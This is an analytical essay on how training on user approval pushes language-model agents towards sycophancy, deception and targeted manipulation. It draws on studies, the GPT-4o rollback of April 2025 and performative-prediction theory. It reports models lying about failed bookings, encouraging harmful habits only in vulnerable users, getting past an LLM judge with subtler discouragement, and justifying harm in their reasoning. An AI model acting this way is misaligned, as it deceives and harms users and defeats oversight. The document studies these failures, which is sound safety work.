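*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a training loop in which all three problems occur. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate the answers. After each round, they selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only separate good and bad examples, not two answers to the same request. The updated model then produced the next round's conversations,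 so the data stayed on-policy.

| Setting | Why the ratings misled | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket | The user could not see the booking tool fail | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Users who took the step enjoyed it at first and rated the agent higher | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
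| Therapy-style conversation | The user wanted support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | The user liked agreement | To agree, even with extreme views |

In most of these settings, the starting model almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Training continued until the average rating stopped rising, and the researchers examined the highest-rated version, as an operator probably would. These loops had therefore reached proxy convergence with an agent that lied about bookings.

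Not every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a majority of simulated users who rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main runs, those descriptions hinted that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held with other cues too.

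A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable users approve of good advice, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users approve of harmful advice.

| Behaviour | Approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.2% |

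An agent that can tell the groups apart doesn't have to please one at the expense of the other. If the minority is smaller, the agent has fewer examples to learn from, but targeting that minority still earns the highest score.

Such harm is also hard to find by sampling. If the support agent began to fail all of the 2% of its customers who are easiest to mislead, an audit of 500 sessions would find about 8 more failures than the usual 100, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 9.

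### What safety data and LLM judges fixed

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up to three quarters of the data, and it made the model look better on safety benchmarks. Even without these examples, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ.

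The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove highly rated conversations that it classified as harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving it a plain prompt, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another variant, they used the removed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best.

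Using a judge to filter the training conversations failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The judge was much worse at recognising this as harm. An operator could catch the lie without a judge by checking the booking record, but no record shows that a customer dropped a sensible plan because the agent discouraged her.

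When the researchers let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning is weak evidence of the model's intent, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The result is still discouraging for operators who hope to detect manipulation by searching the reasoning for bad motives.

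The experiment shows what this kind of training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so, because the researchers specified the simulated users' preferences in prompts. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The models were small, although the effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Exploratory runs with up to ten turns were unstable and showed no significant increase in harm, which the researchers attribute to a weak training method.

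Later work has widened the range of causes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists the experiment alongside studies by Wen and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Together, these studies implicate flawed training examples and biased users as well as feedback. The paper also cites two newer remedies: rewards that specifically penalise deception and signals from a model's monitoring of itself. The study by Wen and colleagues matters most here because it involved real people. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, training on annotators' approval led models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about individual annotators and can't tailor its answers to them.

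### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

A production case followed within months, when OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither of its two posts reports a version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

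Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and no release evaluation measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

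The A/B test was only partly independent of the training signal, because OpenAI's tests of this kind track thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained partly on thumbs ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The test could confirm that the update had raised user approval, but it was unlikely to reveal that higher approval no longer meant better answers.

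Over the weekend OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to soften the behaviour and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Real users did help to expose the problem, as Cursor's engineers would predict, but they did so after release to a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their feedback helped because people at OpenAI interpreted it. An automatic loop that used only the ratings might have kept reinforcing the behaviour.

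Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its earlier post, written just after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and proposed more personalisation. Letting users choose a personality openly seems reasonable, but the targeting in the therapy experiment was also personalisation, which the model learned from ratings without anyone choosing it.

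### How real users rate such answers

Field data suggest that the invented users in the therapy experiment have some real counterparts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's view of reality, or if the user leaves moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the severity, and its grades were within one level of a human reader's in over 95% of cases.

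Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, potential distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Such cases should therefore be less common with shopping or coding agents than with companion apps.

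The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't seem to come from a few topics where people are generous with praise.

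When the harm showed up in the conversation itself, ratings fell in some cases but not in others. Approval was well below average when a user had acted on the AI's advice or judgement and there were signs of regret ("it wasn't me"). It stayed above average when a user had adopted a false belief. Most of the people who acted on such beliefs, in some cases by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions, expressed no regret and kept believing them. These users resemble the customer with the kettle, and a loop that learned from their ratings would produce more answers of the same kind.

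This evidence has limits, several of which Sharma and colleagues point out. People who rate conversations are not typical users. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. A grade of "potential" also doesn't mean that harm occurred. The share of such conversations among the rated ones rose during the year. One possible reason is that as models make fewer obvious mistakes, users complain about them less, and more of the remaining feedback comes from conversations where approval is a poor guide to whether the answer served the user.

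Anthropic's researchers also tested whether a trained preference model would favour disempowering answers as users did. They sampled 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, then selected the ones the model scored highest. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest a worse result, but selecting with the model neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, so it offered no protection against them.

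Random assignment makes cause and effect clearer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants read about a dispute, imagined being the person whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the flattering replies on seven-point scales.

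| Outcome | Written dispute, first experiment | Written dispute, second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect on rated quality in the live chat (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66) looks modest. The interval implies an estimated standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings, so a randomly chosen flattering conversation would outscore a randomly chosen critical one roughly 59% of the time. A single rating is therefore weak evidence of which chatbot the person used. But a loop averages over thousands of ratings, which removes the noise but not the difference in average rating that favors flattery.

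The live chat compared a supportive chatbot with a condemning one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy eight turns of condemnation, and some participants may have been right about their conflict. The live chat shows that people prefer support to condemnation, and that either can change their judgement. It doesn't show how they would rate tactful, honest advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The written disputes are better evidence of harm because the flattering reply contradicted the readers' consensus, but participants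 were only imagining themselves in those disputes.

Telling people that an AI wrote the reply did not protect them from its influence. In the second written experiment, half of the participants believed that the reply came from a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it shifted their judgement about as much as it shifted the others'.

### Asking again after the outcome

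One reply is that operators ask for approval too early. The customer who is pleased with her charger today will be less pleased when it arrives, and a loop that waited until then to ask her would learn the right lesson.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this argument precise. Let s be the true state of the world, such as whether the charger fits, and z the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Her immediate rating reflects what she expects to happen:

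foresight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from her beliefs

The U here is the benefit she can expect from one conversation, including whatever she decides to do next. A rating in hindsight replaces her beliefs with what happens:

hindsight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from the world, or from a model of it

An agent can raise the foresight value just by making her more optimistic. Suppose the charger has a 30% chance of fitting, and a fit is worth +1 to her, a misfit −1 and no exchange 0. Ordering it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so an honest agent would advise against it. If the agent makes her 95% sure of a fit, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. She then orders the charger and rates the agent highly, although the hindsight value is still −0.4.

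Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model plays a shopper who talks to an assistant and decides what to buy. The shopper then learns whether the product met their requirement before saying which of two assistants served them better. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the shopper.

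When the researchers trained an assistant on immediate ratings instead, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true benefit. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants, using answers the assistants had written in advance.

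| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row shows a problem with testing updates on immediate satisfaction. The ratings differ by 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 1, so an A/B test of this size could not have distinguished the harmful assistant from the useful one.

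How far the result carries over depends on what information the simulation has. In the experiment, a table listed every product's features, which amounts to ground truth. The support agent's operator has something similar for refund rules and charger specifications, but not for whether a courier will lose a parcel. People who didn't buy anything got no new information before giving their second rating, so an assistant would have kept its rating after talking someone out of a good purchase, as the booking model learned to do when a judge stopped it from lying.

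Hindsight also works only when the user recognises a bad outcome, as with the charger. It would not have worked for the Claude users who acted on a false belief and still approved, or for the customers whose refunds were a few dollars short.

### What waiting costs a fast loop

Simulation covers only outcomes that a model can predict, and the operator has to wait for the rest. Suppose the support agent's shop adopts Cursor's five-hour update cycle, but takes a week to learn whether a promised refund arrived. Holding back each update until the outcomes are in would keep the data clean, but the loop would make about one update a week instead of 33.

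If the shop keeps the five-hour cycle and trains on outcomes as they arrive, every outcome comes from an agent 33 versions old. Engineers can reweight old data by how much more or less likely the current agent is to give the same answer, but the weights grow quickly. If each update made some answer 5% more likely, 33 updates would make it five times as likely (1.05³³ ≈ 5.0), and a few old sessions could dominate the next update.

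An operator who trains on immediate reactions now and corrects the agent when outcomes come in may notice the harm late. Suppose each update on immediate reactions makes the agent slightly too reassuring and lowers U by 0.1 percentage points. After a week, U has fallen by 3.3 points. The first outcomes to arrive come from the version that was only 0.1 points worse, and they cover about 300 sessions, so the operator could not distinguish the drop from chance variation of around 2.3 points. The decline becomes visible only as later versions' outcomes accumulate, and the agent keeps changing in the meantime.

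Late outcomes are also harder to collect and interpret. A customer may have dealt with several versions of the agent by the time her refund fails, and she may switch to another shop without reporting the failure. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that people may feel regret without returning to the chat to express it. The shop could train a model to predict late outcomes from early reactions, but its predictions, like the propensities, may be wrong for the next version of the agent.

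A more cautious design would match the speed of training to the task. The fast loop would learn only from sessions whose results are known within a few hours, such as order lookups, and sessions that end in a promise would be held back until the shop's records were available. An agent that learns to sound reassuring about order lookups may still sound just as reassuring about refunds, because both kinds of session train the same weights. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one of their settings often spread to others. When Liang and colleagues trained an assistant only on shopping conversations with immediate ratings, it also became slightly more sycophantic on a general benchmark.

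## Where a loop settles when its feedback is biased

An improvement loop changes the reactions it learns from, because each new version of the agent gives users different answers to react to. Repeated updates may eventually bring the agent to a *fixed point*, where another update would leave it unchanged. Whether it gets there depends largely on how strongly users' reactions change with the agent's behaviour, and the quality of the fixed point depends on what those reactions measure.

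### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Organisations usually respond to such shifts in the data by retraining, and the retrained model then shifts the data again.

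Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that come in while the operator runs that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Retraining replaces θ with the settings that would have had the lowest average loss on the latest data:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ′) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is a *stable point* if retraining returns the same model. No other model then fits the data it produces any better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

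ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less its lowest point moves when the data change. The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

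Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is 0 whenever the model's setting is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. A tiny change in the setting can therefore flip every correct answer, and retraining switches the setting between 1 and 0 forever. Alexa's loop did something similar when it kept dropping and relearning its rewrite of "play theme".

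Language-model agents do not meet the conditions either. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework in terms of the network's predictions instead. The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but a customer who has received two wrong refusals may react differently to the third. The number of samples that Perdomo and colleagues require for a given precision also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, which makes it impractical for free text. Their condition still suggests that a loop becomes unstable when reactions depend heavily on what the agent did last.

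According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), deploying updates too often can shift the data so much that it hinders convergence, but an operator who never deploys cannot reach a stable point.

Later work avoids the limit on sensitivity by weakening the definition of stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition to mixtures, in which the operator picks one of several models at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture generates. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result for mixtures that holds however deployment changes the data. It also looks for methods that need few deployments, because releasing a model often costs far more than collecting data. In the alternating example, an equal mixture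 of 0.49 and 0.50 is almost stable, but it misses the correct answer by about 0.5 every time.

### A loop that settles on the wrong value

The invented support agent can show how a loop converges to the wrong place. Let θ be the average number of reassuring sentences it adds to an answer. Suppose one sentence serves customers best, because more would make them too ready to accept a mistake. Their reactions, however, are most favourable at 1 + eθ sentences, where e measures how much they have come to expect from the current agent. Each week the operator picks the setting with the smallest squared distance from what the reactions favour:

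θ_next = 1 + e·θ

For squared loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition of Perdomo and colleagues becomes e < 1 when e is positive.

| Update | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| Eventually | 2 | Grows without limit |

With e = 0.5, the loop settles at two reassuring sentences, because customers who receive two react best to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent then matches their reactions exactly but gives them twice as much reassurance as they need. It gave the right amount after the first update, and every later update moved it further from that amount. The weekly changes kept shrinking, which an operator would probably take as a good sign.

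When the loop converges, it settles at 1/(1 − e) sentences. At e = 0.9, it still converges, but at ten sentences.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for a strongly convex loss whose value changes at a limited rate with the data, every stable point lies close to the *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces. This doesn't protect against biased feedback here, because the performative optimum is defined by the same loss that the operator trains on. That loss is zero at two sentences, so the performative optimum is also two sentences. Users' needs affect the result only if the loss captures them.

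An agent can even move towards a performative optimum by influencing its users. In another example from the paper, a model predicts the toss of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The model's forecasts are more extreme at the optimum than at the stable point, because extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable. If the agent's loss measured how well it predicted customers' reactions, the agent could likewise reduce its loss by making customers more predictable.

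### Passing the best point

The reassurance loop passes through the right setting before reaching the wrong one. Gao and colleagues had already seen a similar rise and fall when they optimised language models against a learned reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it. They then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the highest-scoring of n answers, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the model's output moved away from its starting behaviour.

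The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For a fixed amount of training data, the size of the proxy model predicted how high the gold score would peak. An operator with a gold score could stop at that peak, but the invented shop has only the proxy score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same inverted U in methods that optimise directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It adds that earlier work often took the proxy as given and did not ask how far a particular preference dataset justifies moving the model.

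These experiments held the proxy fixed, whereas a production loop keeps collecting new user reactions. The new data can correct a proxy that wrongly scores an unfamiliar kind of answer, but not if users themselves prefer the worse answer, as shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study did until they learned what they had bought.

### Can the operator remove the agent's influence?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a general version of the recursion in the reassurance example. He assumes that part of what a model predicts is a *stable signal*, which does not depend on the deployed model, and that the rest comes from the model's own influence. When a video platform predicts viewing time, the stable signal might be a video's quality, but the predictions also affect viewing time because the platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch. In the shop, the signal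 is the constant 1 and the agent's influence is eθ.

If the influence is too strong for the loop to converge, the operator can add a penalty δθ² to the squared loss. The update becomes

θ_next = (1 + e·θ) / (1 + δ)

and for positive e it converges whenever δ > e − 1, to the value 1/(1 + δ − e). For the diverging case with e = 1.2, the choice of penalty decides the result.

| Penalty δ | Where the loop settles |
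|---|---|
| 0 | It diverges |
| 0.5 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 0.45 |

All three penalties make the loop converge, but only δ = e makes it converge to what customers need. The operator would have to know e, and Hardt shows how to recover it from three consecutive settings. With settings of 0, 1 and 2.2, the changes are 1 and 1.2, so e is 1.2/1 = 1.2. Subtracting the agent's influence from the second setting leaves 1 − 1.2 × 0 = 1, the stable signal. The operator could stop after two updates and set the agent to one sentence, even though the loop was diverging.

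This works only if the stable signal is what users need. Suppose customers need one reassuring sentence but liked 1.5 from the start, before any agent had influenced them. With e = 0.5, the settings run 0, 1.5, 2.25, and the same calculation gives a signal of 1.5. It removes only the bias that the agent caused, so the customers' original bias remains. Such a bias is realistic, since Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies more highly after reading just one. The ratio also fails to isolate e if customers' expectations change between updates for some other reason.

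Hardt argues that suitably controlled retraining preserves the order in which the stable signal ranks alternatives, but not the signal's absolute size. If clicks depend 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, the platform should still eventually rank by quality. If the operator rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, Hardt's bound on the error shrinks by 10% per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

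That guarantee assumes that the model influences every alternative equally. Suppose honest refusals have a signal of 1.0 and e = 0.2, while reassuring refusals have a signal of 0.8 and e = 0.5, because customers get used to them faster. Without a penalty, the honest refusals settle at 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and the reassuring ones at 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which reverses the ranking. A penalty of δ = 1 would restore the original ranking, at 0.56 against 0.53, but the operator would need to know that it had reversed.

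A supply of independent data is a more dependable remedy. Hardt considers language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of high-quality outside data and text from the previous model. If outside data make up 10% of each round's training set, the remaining error falls by 10% per round and halves within seven rounds. If the operator instead keeps all old data, each new batch of outside data is a smaller share of the growing pool. Halving the error then takes about 1,500 rounds, assuming the pool started at the size of one round's additions.

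For the support agent, the outside data could be answers that expert reviewers had corrected. Hardt's model treats generated text as a neutral copy of the model, but sessions that customers approved of would also push the agent towards approval. Suppose that push lowers U by 0.1 percentage points per round and that corrected answers make up 10% of the data. The shortfall relative to the corrected answers then follows

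gap_next = 0.9 × (gap + 0.1)

and settles at 0.9 points. Without the corrected answers, it would keep widening by 0.1 points a round. A small share of ground truth therefore limits the damage without eliminating it.

### A personal agent that stopped improving

These calculations all assume the update does what the operator intended. In practice, a language model often interprets the complaints and edits the harness, and it can make its own mistakes. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) splits the gap between the deployed agent and an ideal one into three parts, which separates these mistakes from the gap's other causes.

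| Error | The gap it measures | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | From the ideal agent to the best harness of the permitted kind | A more capable kind of harness |
| Generalisation | From that harness to the one that best fits the feedback | More or better feedback |
| Optimisation | From the best-fitting harness to the one the loop deploys | A better update method |

They measured these limits with a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world of phone, payment and music apps. Each simulated user had preferences such as signing text messages with their first name. Programs checked whether the agent followed each preference, so the researchers had ground truth. Their main measure was the *violation rate*, the share of applicable preferences the agent broke.

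Some preferences were hard to follow even when the prompt stated them perfectly, which is approximation error.

| Preference | Stated in the prompt | With a checker that rejects and retries | With the harness doing the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a text with a checksum of its length | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Pay with the user's habitual card | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Note the running total paid to a recipient | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

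By contrast, stating the sign-off rule reduced its violation rate from 1.00 to 0.00. A loop that can only add notes to a prompt may therefore reach a limit that more feedback will not raise. The support agent could reach such a limit on refund totals that depend on several earlier payments.

To test repeated updates, Gan and colleagues gave one simulated user five preferences that the model could follow. The agent worked through 24 training interactions and received complaints about the preferences it broke. After every six interactions, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on six new tasks, three times each. They repeated the process with three random seeds.

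| Method | Violation rate at the end |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.881 |
| List of individual rules, updated one at a time | About 0.48 |
| Rules filed under topics, with new ones replacing old ones | About 0.48 |
| Learned checks with retries | About 0.57 |
| Rewriting the whole memory after each complaint | About 0.69 |
| Rewriting the whole memory, with complete corrections | About 0.78 |
| The last three written reflections | Close to no memory |
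| Oracle: all five preferences stated clearly | 0.071 |

The two best methods, simplified versions of systems called ACE and TEPA, made most of their progress in the first six interactions. After that they fluctuated at about 0.4 above the oracle.

For two of the five preferences, the complaint identified the faulty field but not what the user wanted. The agent might learn that a payment note lacked its category tag, for example, without learning that the tag was "[personal]". If all five rules applied equally often, a method that followed the three revealed rules as well as the oracle did, and always broke the other two, would have a violation rate of 0.6 × 0.071 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.44. Missing information could therefore account for most of the remaining gap, so the gap doesn't establish that such loops get stuck.

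It probably does not explain everything. The method that rewrote its whole memory did no better when it received complete corrections, so it must have been losing or misusing information. With three seeds, the difference between 0.69 and 0.78 is weak evidence that corrections made it worse.

The simulated user was also more helpful than real customers. It complained about every violation the programs detected, complained about nothing else, and never praised a mistake. A loop in the invented shop would have the same difficulties with updating, and its customers would also leave some mistakes unmentioned and praise others.

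### How a converged loop can keep an error

Gan and colleagues prove that a loop can converge while its optimisation error stays above a positive minimum:

long-run optimisation error ≥ μb² / (2(1 + ρ)²)

Here ρ is a number below 1, and each update shrinks the distance between any two harnesses to at most ρ times its previous value. The *update bias* b is how far an update moves the harness that best fits the feedback, which an unbiased update would leave unchanged. The constant μ measures how steeply the error grows with distance from that harness.

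The proof uses probability distributions over harnesses because updates are partly random, but the reasoning is the same for a single harness. Suppose the loop has settled at a distance D from the best-fitting harness, and both receive one more update. The settled harness stays where it is and the best-fitting one moves by b, which leaves them at most ρD apart. The best-fitting harness cannot have moved further than the old distance plus the new one, so b ≤ D + ρD, which gives D ≥ b/(1 + ρ). Since the error grows by at least (μ/2)D², the bound follows.

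The same reasoning applies to the reassurance loop, with distance measured from the right setting of 1. With e = 0.5, an update from that setting moves the loop to 1.5, so b is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. The loop must therefore settle at least 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 away from the right setting, and it actually settles 1 away. The bound is loose here because it also covers loops that overshoot and approach their fixed point from alternating sides, which settle closer to the right setting.

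Gan and colleagues assume that updates contract at a constant rate, that the error grows at least quadratically and that the update bias never fades, but the experiment did not test these assumptions. Their theorem follows largely from the last one, because a loop that always moves away from the best harness cannot settle there. The flat curves in the experiment are consistent with this explanation, but we would also expect them if the user never revealed two of the five answers. A direct test would be to start the agent with the oracle's memory, run several updates and check whether it got worse.

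The theorem also assumes that the error measured from feedback approaches the true error as interactions accumulate, which rules out persistently biased feedback. The only remaining bias comes from the update method, such as an editor model that turns a complaint about a missing signature into a rule requiring the user's full name. If customers' reactions are also biased, even the harness that best fits them is wrong, and the bound does not include that error.

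### How many rules the feedback can support

A loop that edits memory can also store more rules than its feedback supports. Gan and colleagues give an upper bound on the expected error for a memory of L statements:

error ≤ max(d − L, 0)/d + L · exp(−2g² · ⌊n/L⌋)

The user has d yes-or-no preferences, and the loop divides n pieces of feedback equally among the L statements in its memory. Each piece is correct with probability ½ + g, and the loop settles each statement by majority vote. The first term is the share of preferences that the memory leaves out. The second is an upper bound on the chance that at least one vote goes wrong, where ⌊n/L⌋ is the number of pieces per statement, rounded down.

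Take 600 pieces of feedback that are 80% accurate, so g = 0.3, and a user with 20 preferences.

| Statements | Feedback per statement | Preferences left out | Limit on voting errors | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The bound is lowest at 20 statements, one for each preference, but its jump to 0.82 at 30 statements greatly overstates the danger of storing that many. With 20 independent pieces of feedback that are each 80% accurate, the correct answer fails to win a majority only about 0.26% of the time. The bound is large because it uses a loose limit for each vote, adds the limits for all 30 statements and assumes that a single wrong statement makes every task fail.

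In a separate experiment with eight preferences, violations fell from about 0.77 with no memory to 0.20 with ten statements, then rose to between 0.25 and 0.27 with 20 to 150 statements. This resembles the U-shaped bound, but thinner evidence cannot be the cause, because each statement came from a single complaint regardless of the memory's length. The researchers had collected the statements in advance and built longer memories by adding more of them and eventually repeating them. The later statements may have had worse wording, or the model may have overlooked rules in a crowded prompt.

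For an operator who learns from customers, the bound's more serious weakness is its assumption that mistakes are independent. Majority voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but systematic mistakes don't. Suppose customers report 16 of the 20 preferences correctly every time and the other four incorrectly every time, perhaps because they approve of confident answers when they need to be warned about a risk. The feedback is still 80% accurate on average, but the vote gets those four preferences wrong however much data the operator collects. The error is therefore 0.20, more than twice the bound of 0.09.

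More feedback can make the outcome worse. If reactions about one preference are right 40% of the time, a majority vote over 30 of them is correct about one time in ten, and a vote over 300 almost never is. An operator who checks only the average accuracy of the feedback would miss this.

### A convergence proof for online alignment

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a loop that retrains the model itself. In each round, the model writes two answers to a request, a preference source picks the better one, and training makes the model favour answers like the winner. The method builds on an earlier one, SAIL, but Wu and colleagues could guarantee that SAIL's objective has a single well-defined peak only in a small region around the starting model, so they added a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.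 With this penalty, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best value grows roughly as (1/ε) log(1/ε).

The proof requires a preference source that does not change when the model does. It also requires a verdict on every pair of answers, with ties split evenly. For any two answers a and b,

P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1

The average chance that the first of two answers wins is then exactly ½, whatever model wrote them. Because that average is constant, its derivative is zero, which removes a term that would otherwise complicate the proof.

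Users do not behave like this. A customer normally sees one answer, and many say nothing about it. Even if the support agent showed two answers each time, customers might pick a winner for 30% of pairs when the agent sounded hesitant and 15% when it sounded confident. As the agent became more confident in tone, the average chance that the first answer was recorded as the winner would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, so the term would no longer vanish. The proof does not cover a loop whose updates change how often users give feedback.

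It also requires that the model's preferences be a simple function of fixed features, as when an operator trains only the final layer, and that the model's parameters stay within a set distance of their starting values. The loss estimates must give the right direction of improvement on average. The error bound in the main theorem shrinks with more rounds only if the objective's greatest curvature is less than about 1.6 times its smallest. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature limit they can derive is too large to give a meaningful rate, so they assume one that is small enough.

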